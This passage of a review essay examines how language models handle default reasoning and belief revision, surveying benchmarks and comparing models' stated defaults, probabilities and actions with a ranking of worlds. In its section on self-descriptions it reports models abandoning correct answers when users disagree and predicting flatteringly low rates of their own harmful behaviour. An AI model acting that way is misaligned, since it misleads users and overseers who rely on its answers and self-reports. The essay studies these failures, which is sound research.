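The effects of premise order are more damaging. Two premises carry the same information in either order, so by Left Logical Equivalence the answer shouldn't change. Code Llama 13B scored 0 per cent on questions such as whether "sparrows are birds" and "birds fly" support "sparrows fly", and about 80 per cent after the researchers reversed the premises. So at least about 80 per cent of its answers changed, whether or not the answer key is right. Code Llama is a weak model, but order also affected stronger ones. A version of GPT-4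 Turbo fell below chance on the driving-licence pattern when the premise about the individual came first.

Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, assessed 12 models on a much larger test, with about 95,000 questions on whether a subtype inherits a property from its parent type. The questions cover five patterns of reasoning and use about 8,000 rules, which are generics (generalizations without a quantifier such as "all" or "most").

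### Experiments with people

Psychologists had already tested some of the same rules on people. In *Nonmonotonicity and Human Probabilistic Reasoning*, Niki Pfeifer and Gernot Kleiter report four experiments on Cautious Monotonicity, Cut and Right Weakening. For comparison, they tested monotonicity, transitivity and contraposition, which hold in deductive logic but not for defaults. They concluded that people reason nonmonotonically.

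However, they used probability as their standard, not a ranking. They read "if A, normally B" as meaning that B has a probability above 0.5 given A, and judged people's answers by what the laws of probability allow. Pfeifer gives the range for the And rule. If B has probability x given A, and C has probability y given A, then the probability of both given A is at least x + y − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of x and y.

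If x and y are both 0.7, any answer from 0.4 to 0.7 is coherent. But someone who answers 0.45 accepts "normally B" and "normally C" without accepting "normally B and C", which is impossible under a ranking. Good performance in these experiments is therefore direct evidence that people follow the rules of probability, but only indirect evidence that they follow the rules for default conclusions.

The same problem arises when researchers use a probabilistic standard for language models. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) compares a model's beliefs after each turn of a conversation with those of a Bayesian reasoner. A model that matched the Bayesian exactly, and concluded whatever was probable enough, could still violate Cautious Monotonicity and And, as the example of the two lamps showed.

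*An empirical test for patterns of nonmonotonic inference* comes closer to testing for a ranking. It interprets default rules using possibility theory, which orders situations from more to less possible, much as a ranking does. People's answers were consistent with every property the experiment could test, except that Cut failed with one of the two kinds of content. When people withdrew conclusions, the results supported And, Cut and Cautious Monotonicity, but gave weaker support to Rational Monotonicity, the rule that separates a ranking from a partial order.

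None of this tells us whether people conform better than language models, because the two groups answered different questions.

### Keeping a conclusion too long

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) made Belief-R, an early test of revision in language models. It adapts a well-known experiment by the psychologist Ruth Byrne. In her example, we learn that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. We conclude that she will study late. Then we learn that she will study late if the library stays open. Many people now withdraw the conclusion, and in Belief-R the model should too. In other questions, the new condition is just another reason to study, such as having a textbook to read, and the model should keep its conclusion. They tested about 30 models, and those that were good at withdrawing conclusions were often bad at keeping them.

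The correct answer in the library example, which is to withdraw the conclusion, is hard to reconcile with a ranking. The model has already concluded "she will study late there", and if we read "if ... then" truth-functionally, this entails "if the library stays open, she will study late there". By Cautious Monotonicity, learning the second sentence should not change the model's conclusions. A model with a perfect score would therefore not fit any ranking of worlds that describe only essays and libraries. People withdraw the conclusion because mentioning the opening hours suggests that the library may be closed, so the worlds would also have to describe what the speaker chose to mention.

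Later tests mostly report the opposite fault, that models don't withdraw conclusions when they should. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) took problems from two existing sets of logic puzzles and changed one premise in each problem. The change could add support for a statement, remove support for it, add a fact that defeats it, or add something irrelevant. The model labelled the statement true, false or uncertain before and after the change.

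Qwen3-1.7B got 20 of 30 problems right before the change and 14 after it. It was right every time Dhanda added support and wrong every time he removed support or added a defeating fact. Phi-4-mini did better, with 19 of 20 right before and 17 after. Qwen3-0.6B answered "uncertain" to everything after the change. These models are very small, and 20 or 30 problems each are too few for the exact scores to mean much, but Qwen3-1.7B clearly handled added support better than removed support.

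A model that keeps a conclusion despite strong contrary evidence is making a mistake, but its conclusions can still fit a ranking. Suppose every world in which Tweety flies is ranked as more plausible than every world in which Tweety doesn't. A model that follows this ranking will conclude that Tweety flies unless what it has learned logically implies that Tweety doesn't.

In Dhanda's test, the right answer when a supporting premise is removed is "uncertain", because the remaining premises don't settle the question. A model that still answers "true" may be treating the statement as a default, which is wrong in a logic puzzle but violates no postulate. The failures with defeating facts are more serious if the new premises imply that the statement is false, because then a model that accepts them and still answers "true" violates either Closure or Consistency.

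Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, studied the same fault on a larger scale with more recent models. Their program generates default rules about things with invented names, so that models can't rely on remembered facts. It then reveals new facts one at a time, and after each fact the model classifies a hypothesis as true, false or unknown. The main test set has 900 conversations. Some use chains of default rules, and others use hierarchies in which subclasses inherit properties from their parent classes unless something blocks the inheritance.

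The researchers took cases where the model had just accepted the hypothesis and compared its accuracy when the next fact supported the hypothesis with its accuracy when the next fact defeated it. The table gives the difference in percentage points. A larger number means the model did worse with defeating facts relative to supporting ones.

| Model | Default rules | Inheritance |
| --- | --- | --- |
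| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60 | 32 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 26B (mixture of experts) | −1 | 31 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 36 |

With default rules, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer after only 3.5 per cent of the defeating facts. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the human tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it, but their measure can't separate that from a tendency to answer "yes". In these comparisons, the right answer is "yes" after a supporting fact and "no" after a defeating one, so a model that always answered "yes" would have a gap of 100 points in accuracy between the two, even if it didn't favour its own beliefs. GPT-5.1's smaller gap for inheritance shows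 that it doesn't always answer "yes", but either tendency could still contribute to the gap. Separating them would require cases where the model has rejected a hypothesis and then receives evidence for it.

For the default rules, the researchers also asked the models whether each new fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4 per cent of the defeating facts as weakening the hypothesis, but gave the right answer about the hypothesis in only 20.3 per cent of these cases. Sadhu and colleagues describe such models as knowing the answer without giving it.

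In a ranking function, though, a belief can become weaker and still be held. With the penguin ranking, the system initially believes with strength 2 that Tweety isn't a flying penguin. When it learns that Tweety is a penguin, the strength falls to 1, but the system still holds the belief. Saying that a fact weakens a hypothesis and that the hypothesis is still true is therefore consistent, unless "weakens" means "overturns", as it does in the key for these cases.

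Another experiment is harder to reconcile with a ranking, because the answers changed when the researchers asked about the effect of each fact before asking about the hypothesis. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy in labelling defeating facts fell from 97.0 to 26.4 per cent. The mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, which had shown no gap with default rules, now had a gap of 26 points. The model had the same information about the invented things in both cases, so no ranking of worlds that describe only those things can reproduce both sets of answers about the hypothesis.

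### Giving up too much

*AGM-Bench* (2026) is the only one of these benchmarks designed to test the AGM postulates themselves. It uses 2,400 synthetic scenarios and seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. All the models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates, so they generally accepted new information without contradicting themselves. They systematically violated Inclusion, which the benchmark describes as minimal change, and Preservation, which it describes as stability of unrelated beliefs.

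Neither description matches the usual postulate. *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) notes that Preservation can be another name for Vacuity, which forbids giving up beliefs when the new information is consistent with all of them. AGM-Bench lists Vacuity separately, so its Preservation must be a different requirement. Stability of unrelated beliefs sounds more like Parikh's condition, which AGM doesn't include. Full-meet revision satisfies all eight AGM postulates but gives up unrelated beliefs. A model that loses unrelated beliefs after information that contradicts what it believes may therefore still follow a ranking, and only losses after information consistent with its beliefs would rule one out.

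Inclusion rules out the opposite error, adding beliefs that don't follow from the old ones and the new information. It doesn't restrict a system that learns something contradicting its beliefs, so it isn't a general principle of minimal change either. Testing it also requires knowing everything the model already believes. If a tester counts only the sentences in the prompt, a model that learns that Tweety is a bird and concludes that Tweety flies will seem to violate Inclusion, though it may have already believed that Tweety flies if it is a bird. Synthetic scenarios reduce this problem, but the violations of Inclusion are convincing only if the test accounts for such background beliefs.

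Sadhu and colleagues measured a similar failure using facts about a different branch of the hierarchy, which shouldn't affect the hypothesis. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer in 36 per cent of these cases, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B did so in fewer than 1 per cent.

Even the Llama result doesn't necessarily violate Rational Monotonicity. Suppose a model starts from the premises that birds fly and that sparrows and robins are birds, and we then add that robins don't fly. The model had probably already concluded that robins fly, and the rule requires it to keep its other conclusions only when the new information doesn't contradict what it had concluded. If we apply System Z to a particular sparrow and a particular robin together, adding that the robin doesn't fly removes the conclusion that the sparrow does, because a second violation at the same level doesn't raise a world's rank.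 This is the drowning problem again, and although dropping the conclusion about the sparrow is bad reasoning, it is consistent with a ranking.

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a format close to the quick method of recovering a ranking, in which the system lists every world it still considers possible. In the paper's benchmark, BeliefTrack, the model has to find either a hidden rule about triples of numbers, such as "the sum is greater than 10", or a fault in an electrical circuit. After each piece of evidence, the model lists every rule or fault that the evidence still allows.

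The researchers counted three kinds of failure. They tried each puzzle three times and counted it as failed if any attempt failed.

| Failure | What happens | Qwen3.5-9B, rules | Qwen3.5-9B, circuits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed Stay | The list is wrong after redundant evidence. | 47.0% | 43.2% |
| Failed Update | The list is wrong after a correction to earlier evidence. | 60.0% | 62.7% |
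| Failed Isolation | The list is right without irrelevant text and wrong with it. | 83.7% | 95.4% |

Counting the worst of three attempts raises these figures. If attempts fail independently, a rate of 47 per cent corresponds to about 19 per cent for a single attempt. The first measure also counts a model as failing to stay if it had the wrong list from the beginning and kept it, so a failure doesn't show that the model changed its conclusions. If the list did change after evidence that the model already accepted, that would violate Cut or Cautious Monotonicity, but the failure rate doesn't distinguish lists that changed from lists that were wrong all along.

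The effect of irrelevant text is more informative because the researchers compared answers with and without it. Some of these failures could be due to chance, since a model that made random errors a quarter of the time, with or without the extra text, would fail on about 46 per cent of the puzzles. Qwen3.5-9B's failure rates are far higher, so the text probably affected its answers.

That rules out a ranking if the model put candidates back on the list, but not if it only removed them. Putting candidates back means withdrawing conclusions after learning something that the model presumably hadn't expected to be false, which violates Rational Monotonicity. Removing candidates only adds conclusions, which a ranking allows.

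### Is withdrawing a premise a revision?

Several of these tests take information away. In Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona's *ReviseQA*, each turn of a conversation adds or removes facts and rules, and the model must reconsider its conclusion. *ReviseQA* reports that current models often fail to stay logically consistent. AGM-Bench found that, over several revisions, models tended to keep retracted information and also gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. BeliefTrack's corrections replace one piece of evidence with another.

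AGM revision always adds a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats removing a belief, called contraction, as a separate operation. Contraction has a similar theorem. Aravanis explains that a contraction function satisfies the corresponding postulates exactly when a faithful ranking produces it.

Withdrawing a premise needn't be contraction. Suppose we tell a system with the penguin ranking that Tweety is a bird, then that Tweety is a penguin, and then withdraw the second statement. The system could start again from "bird" alone and conclude that Tweety flies, applying the same inference relation to a different premise. If it contracts instead, it keeps the ordinary penguin world and adds the most plausible world in which Tweety isn't a penguin, the sparrow world. Tweety flies in only one of these worlds, so the system doesn't conclude either that Tweety flies or that Tweety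 doesn't.

Both responses follow a ranking, but the benchmarks count only one as correct. In BeliefTrack, the right answer after a correction is whatever follows from the corrected list of evidence. A system could fail this test while satisfying both the AGM and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. For example, a system with no views about two lamps, A and B, learns that A is on, then that B is on, and then receives a correction that A is off. The corrected list implies that A is off and B is on. Under natural revision, however, the system ends up with no view about B. The two worlds in which A is off were tied before the report about B, and they stayed tied because that report promoted only the world in which both lamps are on.

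So a model that handles corrections badly may have a ranking but a poor method of revision. A cleaner test would be to withdraw a premise and then restore it. A system that starts again from its premises gets all its old conclusions back. So does one that uses AGM contraction, because of what the encyclopedia calls the recovery postulate: removing a belief and then reinserting it restores all the original beliefs. If a model ended up with different conclusions about Tweety, its choice between the two operations couldn't explain the difference.

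When someone withdraws a premise in a conversation with a language model, the premise usually stays in the model's input, followed by the message that withdraws it. The model therefore draws its new conclusion from a longer text. A ranking could describe this if its possible worlds included who said what and whether they took it back, but most benchmarks treat the withdrawn statement as if it had disappeared.

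### Extended reasoning and newer models

The evidence on whether longer reasoning helps is mixed. Chain-of-thought prompting made most of the better models Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested less accurate. With extended thinking, Qwen3-32B's gap in DeReLab fell from 67 points to 1. In AGM-Bench, models trained to reason were better than ordinary chat models at a single revision, but got worse faster over a series of revisions.

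The first two results are probably compatible. The answers to Kirkpatrick and Sterken's questions depend on what "defeasibly infer" means, and a model that reasons about this at length can end up applying the standards of deduction. Their models were also not trained for extended reasoning in the way Qwen3-32B was. DeReLab states all the rules, so a model can work out the answer by tracing which ones apply. The AGM-Bench result is harder to explain, because DeReLab's conversations also have many turns. The two reasoning models named in AGM-Bench, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both date from early 2025, so the weakness may be specific to that generation of models.

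More recent models still make these errors. In a pilot study by Xu and colleagues using 135 rule puzzles that contained irrelevant text, Qwen3.5-Plus made errors on 46.7 per cent of the puzzles, DeepSeek-V3.2 on 31.9 per cent and GPT-5.2 on 20.0 per cent. A search found no comparable results for the strongest models released in the second half of 2026, which score much higher than these three on other reasoning tests.

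Training can also change the results quickly. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3.5-9B for listing the right candidates in the rule puzzles. Failures to update fell from 60 to 8 per cent on those puzzles, and from 62.7 to 21.4 per cent on the circuit puzzles, which weren't part of the training. Failures caused by irrelevant text in the rule puzzles fell from 83.7 to 18.6 per cent, although the training examples contained no such text. Telling the model in the prompt how to keep track of the evidence had helped much less, and sometimes made the results worse.

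## How can a system's stated commitments differ from the ranking it uses?

In most of the tests described so far, researchers supplied the rules and scored the model's conclusions. But models also state rules themselves. A system may say that penguins normally don't fly, yet fail to conclude that Tweety doesn't fly when it learns that Tweety is a penguin, because answering a general question and drawing a conclusion about a particular case are separate tasks.

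### Matching statements to conclusions

An observer can test each of the system's stated defaults, which have the form "if φ, normally ψ", by restarting the system, telling it only φ, and asking about ψ. The default holds if the system concludes ψ, and fails if the system concludes that ψ is false or draws no conclusion about ψ. Under the Ramsey test, which *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* uses to interpret φ |~ ψ, accepting a conditional means drawing its conclusion, so there could be no mismatch.

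The observer also has to check that a statement expresses a default. Someone who accepts "Ducks lay eggs" and learns that Donald is a duck still shouldn't conclude that Donald lays eggs, because male ducks don't. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) used a rule to predict how acceptable people and twelve language models would find such sentences, based on their own ratings of how common the property is and how strongly it indicates the kind of thing in question. Both people and models accepted "Ducks lay eggs" more readily than the rule predicted. Conversely, Kirkpatrick and Sterken note that "Canadians are right-handed" is false as a generic, although most Canadians are. A system could reject that sentence and still sensibly expect a particular Canadian to be right-handed.

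Asking whether a sentence is acceptable can give a different answer from asking whether it is accurate. Almost every model in the study accepted "Tables are 10 feet long", but half of them rated it inaccurate. A safer question is, "If all you knew was that something is a duck, would you conclude that it lays eggs?"

### Four kinds of divergence

Suppose a system has stated the three usual defaults: birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins don't fly. The table shows four ways its statements and conclusions could fail to fit a single ranking.

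| What goes wrong | Example | How to detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stated default fails. | On learning that Tweety is a penguin, the system concludes that Tweety flies. | Give the system the "if" part of each default on its own. |
| The stated defaults all hold, but a case they don't mention comes out unexpectedly. | The system concludes that penguins have no wings. | Complete the list by a chosen method, such as System Z, and compare the resulting predictions with the system's conclusions. |
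| No ranking satisfies the stated list. | The system also says that birds are normally penguins. | Run System Z's sorting procedure on the list. |
| The conclusions follow no ranking. | The three defaults hold, but on learning that Tweety is a bird and not a penguin, the system concludes that Tweety doesn't fly. | Recover a ranking from pairs of worlds and test it on other questions. |

An unexpected conclusion contradicts nothing the system has stated. It may only mean that the observer chose the wrong method for completing the list.

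Adding details to a premise is a good way to find such surprises, because a stated default can hold by coincidence. Suppose a system says that penguins don't fly, but it actually treats black birds as flightless. If it learns only that Tweety is a penguin, it concludes that Tweety is black and doesn't fly, which matches its statement. But if it learns that Tweety is a white penguin, it concludes that Tweety flies.

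*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar coincidence in a visual puzzle. The model o3 had to infer a rule from examples, and the rule it stated was to delete the most frequent colour. This picked out the right shape in each example only because that shape was grey and grey happened to be the most frequent colour.

An observer can sometimes tell from a list of defaults alone that no ranking satisfies all of them, but not which one will fail. For example, no ranking that includes all eight worlds satisfies the three usual defaults plus "birds are normally penguins", although any three of the four can be satisfied together. If the system follows such a ranking, at least one of the four must fail, and the observer has to test the system's conclusions to find out which. If all four hold when tested, the system doesn't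 follow such a ranking.

A system's answers can also match every default it states without fitting any ranking, as the last row of the table shows. The observer can measure how far the answers are from fitting one by finding the smallest number that would have to change. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes similar measures for other kinds of coherence. For stated probabilities, one such measure is the largest profit per unit staked that someone could guarantee by betting against the model, which is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. These measures don't require an answer key, because they compare a model's answers only with each other.

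### Swapping two penguins

Suppose the system states the three usual defaults but uses a version of the penguin ranking in which the ordinary penguin and the flying penguin that is a bird have swapped places.

| Worlds | Original rank | Swapped rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sparrow, bat, stone | 0 | 0 |
| ostrich | 1 | 1 |
| ordinary penguin | 1 | 2 |
| flying penguin that is a bird | 2 | 1 |
| two penguins that are not birds | 2 | 2 |

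Two of the three stated defaults still hold. The sparrow is still the most plausible bird, so birds fly. The most plausible penguin is still a bird, so penguins are birds. But the most plausible penguin now flies, so when the system learns that Tweety is a penguin, it concludes that Tweety flies.

The swap reverses only one of the 28 pairs of worlds, the two penguins that changed places. Six other pairs change between a tie and a strict order. For instance, the ostrich and the ordinary penguin used to be tied, but the ostrich is now more plausible. This changes a conclusion that none of the stated defaults covers. On learning that Tweety is a flightless bird, the system used to leave open whether Tweety was a penguin, but it now concludes that Tweety isn't.

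The swap is hard to notice in conversations about other things. Before it learns anything, the system has the same beliefs under both rankings, because both put the same three worlds at rank 0. Of the 255 logically distinct, consistent inputs, only 22 lead to different conclusions, and all of them rule out the sparrow, the bat and the stone. For inputs chosen at random, the original ranking would predict the system's conclusions about 91 per cent of the time. It would be less reliable for someone who asked mainly about penguins.

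Comparing the swapped ranking with the original also overstates how far the system's ranking departs from its stated defaults, because the three defaults don't require the original ranking. They would also hold if the ostrich were at rank 1, the ordinary penguin at 2, the flying penguin that is a bird at 3, and the other two penguins at 4. This ranking differs from the swapped one on only four pairs, reversing the same pair and breaking three ties. No ranking that satisfies the defaults is closer, so four is a fairer measure of the divergence than seven.

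### The form of the question

Most published comparisons of what language models say and do are about choices. Choices reflect preferences among actions, which are different from a ranking of worlds by plausibility. Someone may prefer that Tweety stay in the enclosure but find it more plausible that Tweety will escape. These studies are therefore mostly indirect evidence about defaults, but they suggest several reasons why a system's statements and conclusions might differ.

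One reason is that a general question about a principle and a choice in a concrete scenario may not test the same thing. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions about principles, with ten paraphrases of each, and matched them with choices in concrete scenarios. They compared how often a model favoured a principle in its general answers with how often its concrete choices followed it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to about 84 per cent of the general questions.

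Some of these differences aren't contradictions. In one example, GPT-4.1 said that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a deviation from a utilitarian principle. But the general question was only about sacrificing one life, so the second choice, though perhaps surprising, didn't contradict the model's stated commitment.

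Another of their questions comes closer to default inference. The general version is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. In the concrete version, the model is told that a nurse walked into the room and has to fill in "she" or "he" in the next sentence. A model that chooses "she" seems to be drawing a default conclusion from "nurse". But the general question is about how models ought to behave, and someone can think that a nurse is probably a woman and also think that models shouldn't assume so.

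The concrete question also offers no neutral answer, so a model that finds both possibilities equally plausible still has to pick a pronoun. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) varied the permitted answers for 24 models. When models could answer neutrally or abstain when asked for their preferences, the preferences they did state agreed much better with their forced choices. But when models could also abstain from the concrete choices, so many did that the correlation between stated preferences and choices fell to around zero or below.

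This makes it hard to interpret any single measure of the gap between stated and revealed preferences. The gap may still be at least partly real, since the results with abstention are no more consistent than those without it. For default conclusions, the observer should at least offer "yes", "no" and "can't tell" for both the general and the particular question, and count "can't tell" as an answer.

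Better questions can't remove every mismatch, because a system may fail to apply a rule it has been given. Mahajan and colleagues put models' stated preferences into their instructions before asking them to choose in a set of moral dilemmas, but the choices still didn't reliably match the preferences. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a simpler case, in which Llama-3.1-70B had to decide whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The researchers told it to assume that they were, read from left to right, and change its answer if it found a counterexample. This helped with short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences got longer. The model failed to carry out the procedure, and its answers aren't evidence that it was following a different rule.

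### Changes of context

A statement from the start of a conversation may differ from a conclusion at the end, even with identical wording, because the model has changed in between. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions and gave them tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position. They repeated both after the models had debated each other, or had read about or researched a topic. The table shows the percentage that shifted.

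| Model and activity | Stated positions | Tool choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7 | 40.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7 | 9.9 |

The debates were about safety and moral dilemmas, and the research was about political topics. Statements shifted more than behaviour for GPT-5 in debate, and less in the other two rows, so neither was consistently more stable. We also can't tell from the totals whether a model changed its statements and its behaviour on the same questions. If both figures were 40 per cent, the model's statements and behaviour could have stayed consistent with each other, or its statements could have changed on some subjects and its behaviour on others.

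Seeing several rules together can also change how a model judges each one. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) studied models that judge whether a response violates a set of rules. When all the rules came in one request, the models' overall verdicts were almost perfectly consistent with their judgments of the individual rules. But those verdicts significantly contradicted the judgments the same models made when each rule came in a separate request.

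An observer who asks for all of a system's defaults in one message and then tests each conclusion in a fresh conversation could run into the same problem. The system may state that penguins don't fly right after stating that birds fly, but miss the exception when only a penguin is mentioned. Collecting each statement in its own conversation removes this difference. It doesn't settle which context matters in practice, though, because someone who uses the system in long conversations needs to know what it concludes there.

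The system's own reasoning is also part of the context. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If a system reasons separately before stating a default and before drawing a conclusion, the two may differ even when the observer's questions stay the same. Repeating each question would show whether the difference is larger than the variation in either answer alone.

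### Generic self-descriptions

The observer could also look for a default by asking the system what it would conclude if it learned that something was a penguin. To answer, the system has to predict its own behaviour, which models seem to do poorly.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran nine evaluations on twelve model configurations from six laboratories, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 with and without extra reasoning. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed, with a separate rate for each academic subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates.

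| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The model's description of itself, from an outline of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |

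Seeing the questions made the predictions more accurate, but asking about the model itself didn't. Predictions about AI agents in general were at least as accurate, and the other models' predictions about themselves were even more accurate. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave and little special knowledge of their own tendencies. Asking about the model itself also introduced a bias, because models predicted lower rates for themselves than for a generic agent when a high rate would be harmful. The difference averaged 0.15 when they had only an outline of the situation.

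A model can't have special knowledge of itself where all models behave alike, as they nearly did on some evaluations. On others, most of the reliable variation was specific to each model, but the self-descriptions still didn't capture it. Frontier models' self-descriptions weren't detectably better than smaller models', although the results were too uncertain to rule out a small improvement.

This is strong evidence against relying on a system's account of what it would conclude. It is weaker evidence against relying on ordinary statements such as "penguins don't fly", which a system can make from what it knows about penguins without knowing anything about itself. The evaluations also measured how often models did things like misuse tools or give in to users, which are not conclusions about the world.

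The comparison with other models is worth copying, however. If a system says that penguins don't fly and concludes that Tweety the penguin doesn't, its statement correctly predicts its conclusion, but almost any other system's statement would have predicted it too. To find out whether a system's stated defaults describe its own ranking, an observer needs to ask questions on which systems reach different conclusions and check whether each system's statements predict its own conclusions better than they predict the other systems' conclusions.

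### Goals as well as beliefs

The definition of a conclusion in the opening section included actions, such as ordering a net to cover Tweety's enclosure. An action is a less direct sign of a conclusion than an answer is, because it also depends on what the system is trying to achieve. Suppose a net costs 10 pounds and losing Tweety would cost 1,000. If the net is certain to work, ordering it is worthwhile whenever the chance that Tweety would fly away is above 1 per cent. A system with the original penguin ranking could conclude that Tweety the penguin doesn't fly and still sensibly order the net. An observer who saw only the purchase might think the system was using the swapped ranking.

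In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's beliefs with its decisions without assuming the model's preferences. They described a patient and asked a model for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They did this five times for each of 200 patients in each of four medical tasks, using DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5.

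If a model's reported probability reflects all the information it uses about whether a patient is ill, then its diagnoses shouldn't help predict who is ill among patients with the same reported probability. Suppose a model reports 30 per cent for two groups of patients but diagnoses the disease only in one, and a larger share of that group turns out to have it. The model must have used information it left out of its report, however it weighs the harms of a wrong diagnosis.

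All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but the amount of missing information was often small. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and by 5 to 6 per cent for the other models. A model could also fail just by rounding its probabilities. Suppose it believes one patient has a 28 per cent chance of illness and another has 32 per cent, reports 30 per cent for both, and diagnoses only the second. Its decisions then contain information that its reports omit, though it has hardly misstated its beliefs.

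Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the decisions shifted consistently in one direction as the reported probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations. Six more combinations were compatible with a weaker version of this condition, and one, Llama 4 Scout on children with fever, violated it. So the reports were related to the decisions in most cases, though they were incomplete.

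Smolin and Wilder's main experiment gives a more favourable picture. They chose 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They gave nine models 16 questions about each case, three about how likely something was and 13 that required a decision. From some of a model's answers, they inferred a single number for each case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. They then tested whether that number could predict the model's other answers.

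For highly capable models, this number ordered the remaining answers correctly in about 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. In the best models, the probability the model reported when asked directly had over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Smolin and Wilder conclude that such models are usefully described as having beliefs.

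The two studies don't really conflict, because Yamin and colleagues' test can detect a small amount of missing information even in a report that predicts decisions well. Smolin and Wilder applied a version of the same test and found that the amount missing was usually small for capable models.

Smolin and Wilder also varied the stakes, which helps to separate goals from beliefs. They described the same decision as a probability threshold, as penalties for different errors, and as a bet. For example, if only the average number of points matters, acting when the probability is above one third is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was described as a bet, which could be an effect of the wording or of caution about losing. The strongest models showed little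 of this difference.

These results make it more likely that a capable model's statement and its decision about the same case have a common source. They don't show that its conclusions follow a ranking, because the experiment infers a separate number for each case and doesn't test how the numbers for different premises relate to each other. For example, a model could consistently report, bet and decide that a bird flies and that a green bird doesn't. It would still violate Rational Monotonicity if it hadn't concluded that birds aren't green.

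A person's choices can be used to test beliefs and goals jointly. Andrews describes a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito about choices among investments that pay different amounts in different states of the world. The theorem gives a condition that the choices meet exactly when some set of probabilities and a suitable utility function together explain all of them. Meeting the condition doesn't show that the beliefs are true or the goals good. A similar test for rankings would have to check whether some ranking and some set of goals could together explain a system's actions. Almost any actions would pass if the test put no limits on the goals.

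### Beliefs decoded from an agent

A system's reports and actions can differ even when the task is simple. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model could see the whole grid at every step. In three failures they examined, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose to move that way.

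This resembles the failure of a stated default more closely than the studies of preferences do, because the model's report is about the world and its action makes no sense if the report is right. But Okcu and colleagues present the three cases as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often this happens. They also obtained the reports by asking the model separately, so the model may not have been representing the wall when it chose its move.

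The researchers' main measure, the belief-action gap, is the value the model loses by taking its actual move instead of the best one, given estimates of its beliefs and values. They estimated its beliefs about its position, the key and the door by probing its internal activity, and inferred how much it valued each position from its choices, without using its own reports. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when they forced the model to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

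After the reasoning, the probes identified the model's exact position less often, falling from 34.8 to 13.1 per cent on states they hadn't seen in training. The improvement therefore seems to have come from a better match between the moves and the available information. However, the inferred values predicted the model's moves poorly, getting 29.2 per cent right before the reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the change in the gap may come from the estimates.

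### Testing defaults directly

None of these studies asked a model to state a default about the world, then gave it only the "if" part and compared its conclusion with the stated default. Such a test would be easy to run. It could use invented animals, which would make it harder for a model to rely on familiar facts, and small differences in the information about them could lead different models to adopt different defaults. The observer would give the model this information and ask whether the animals normally fly. In a separate conversation, with the same information and the same possible answers, the observer would ask whether a particular one flies.

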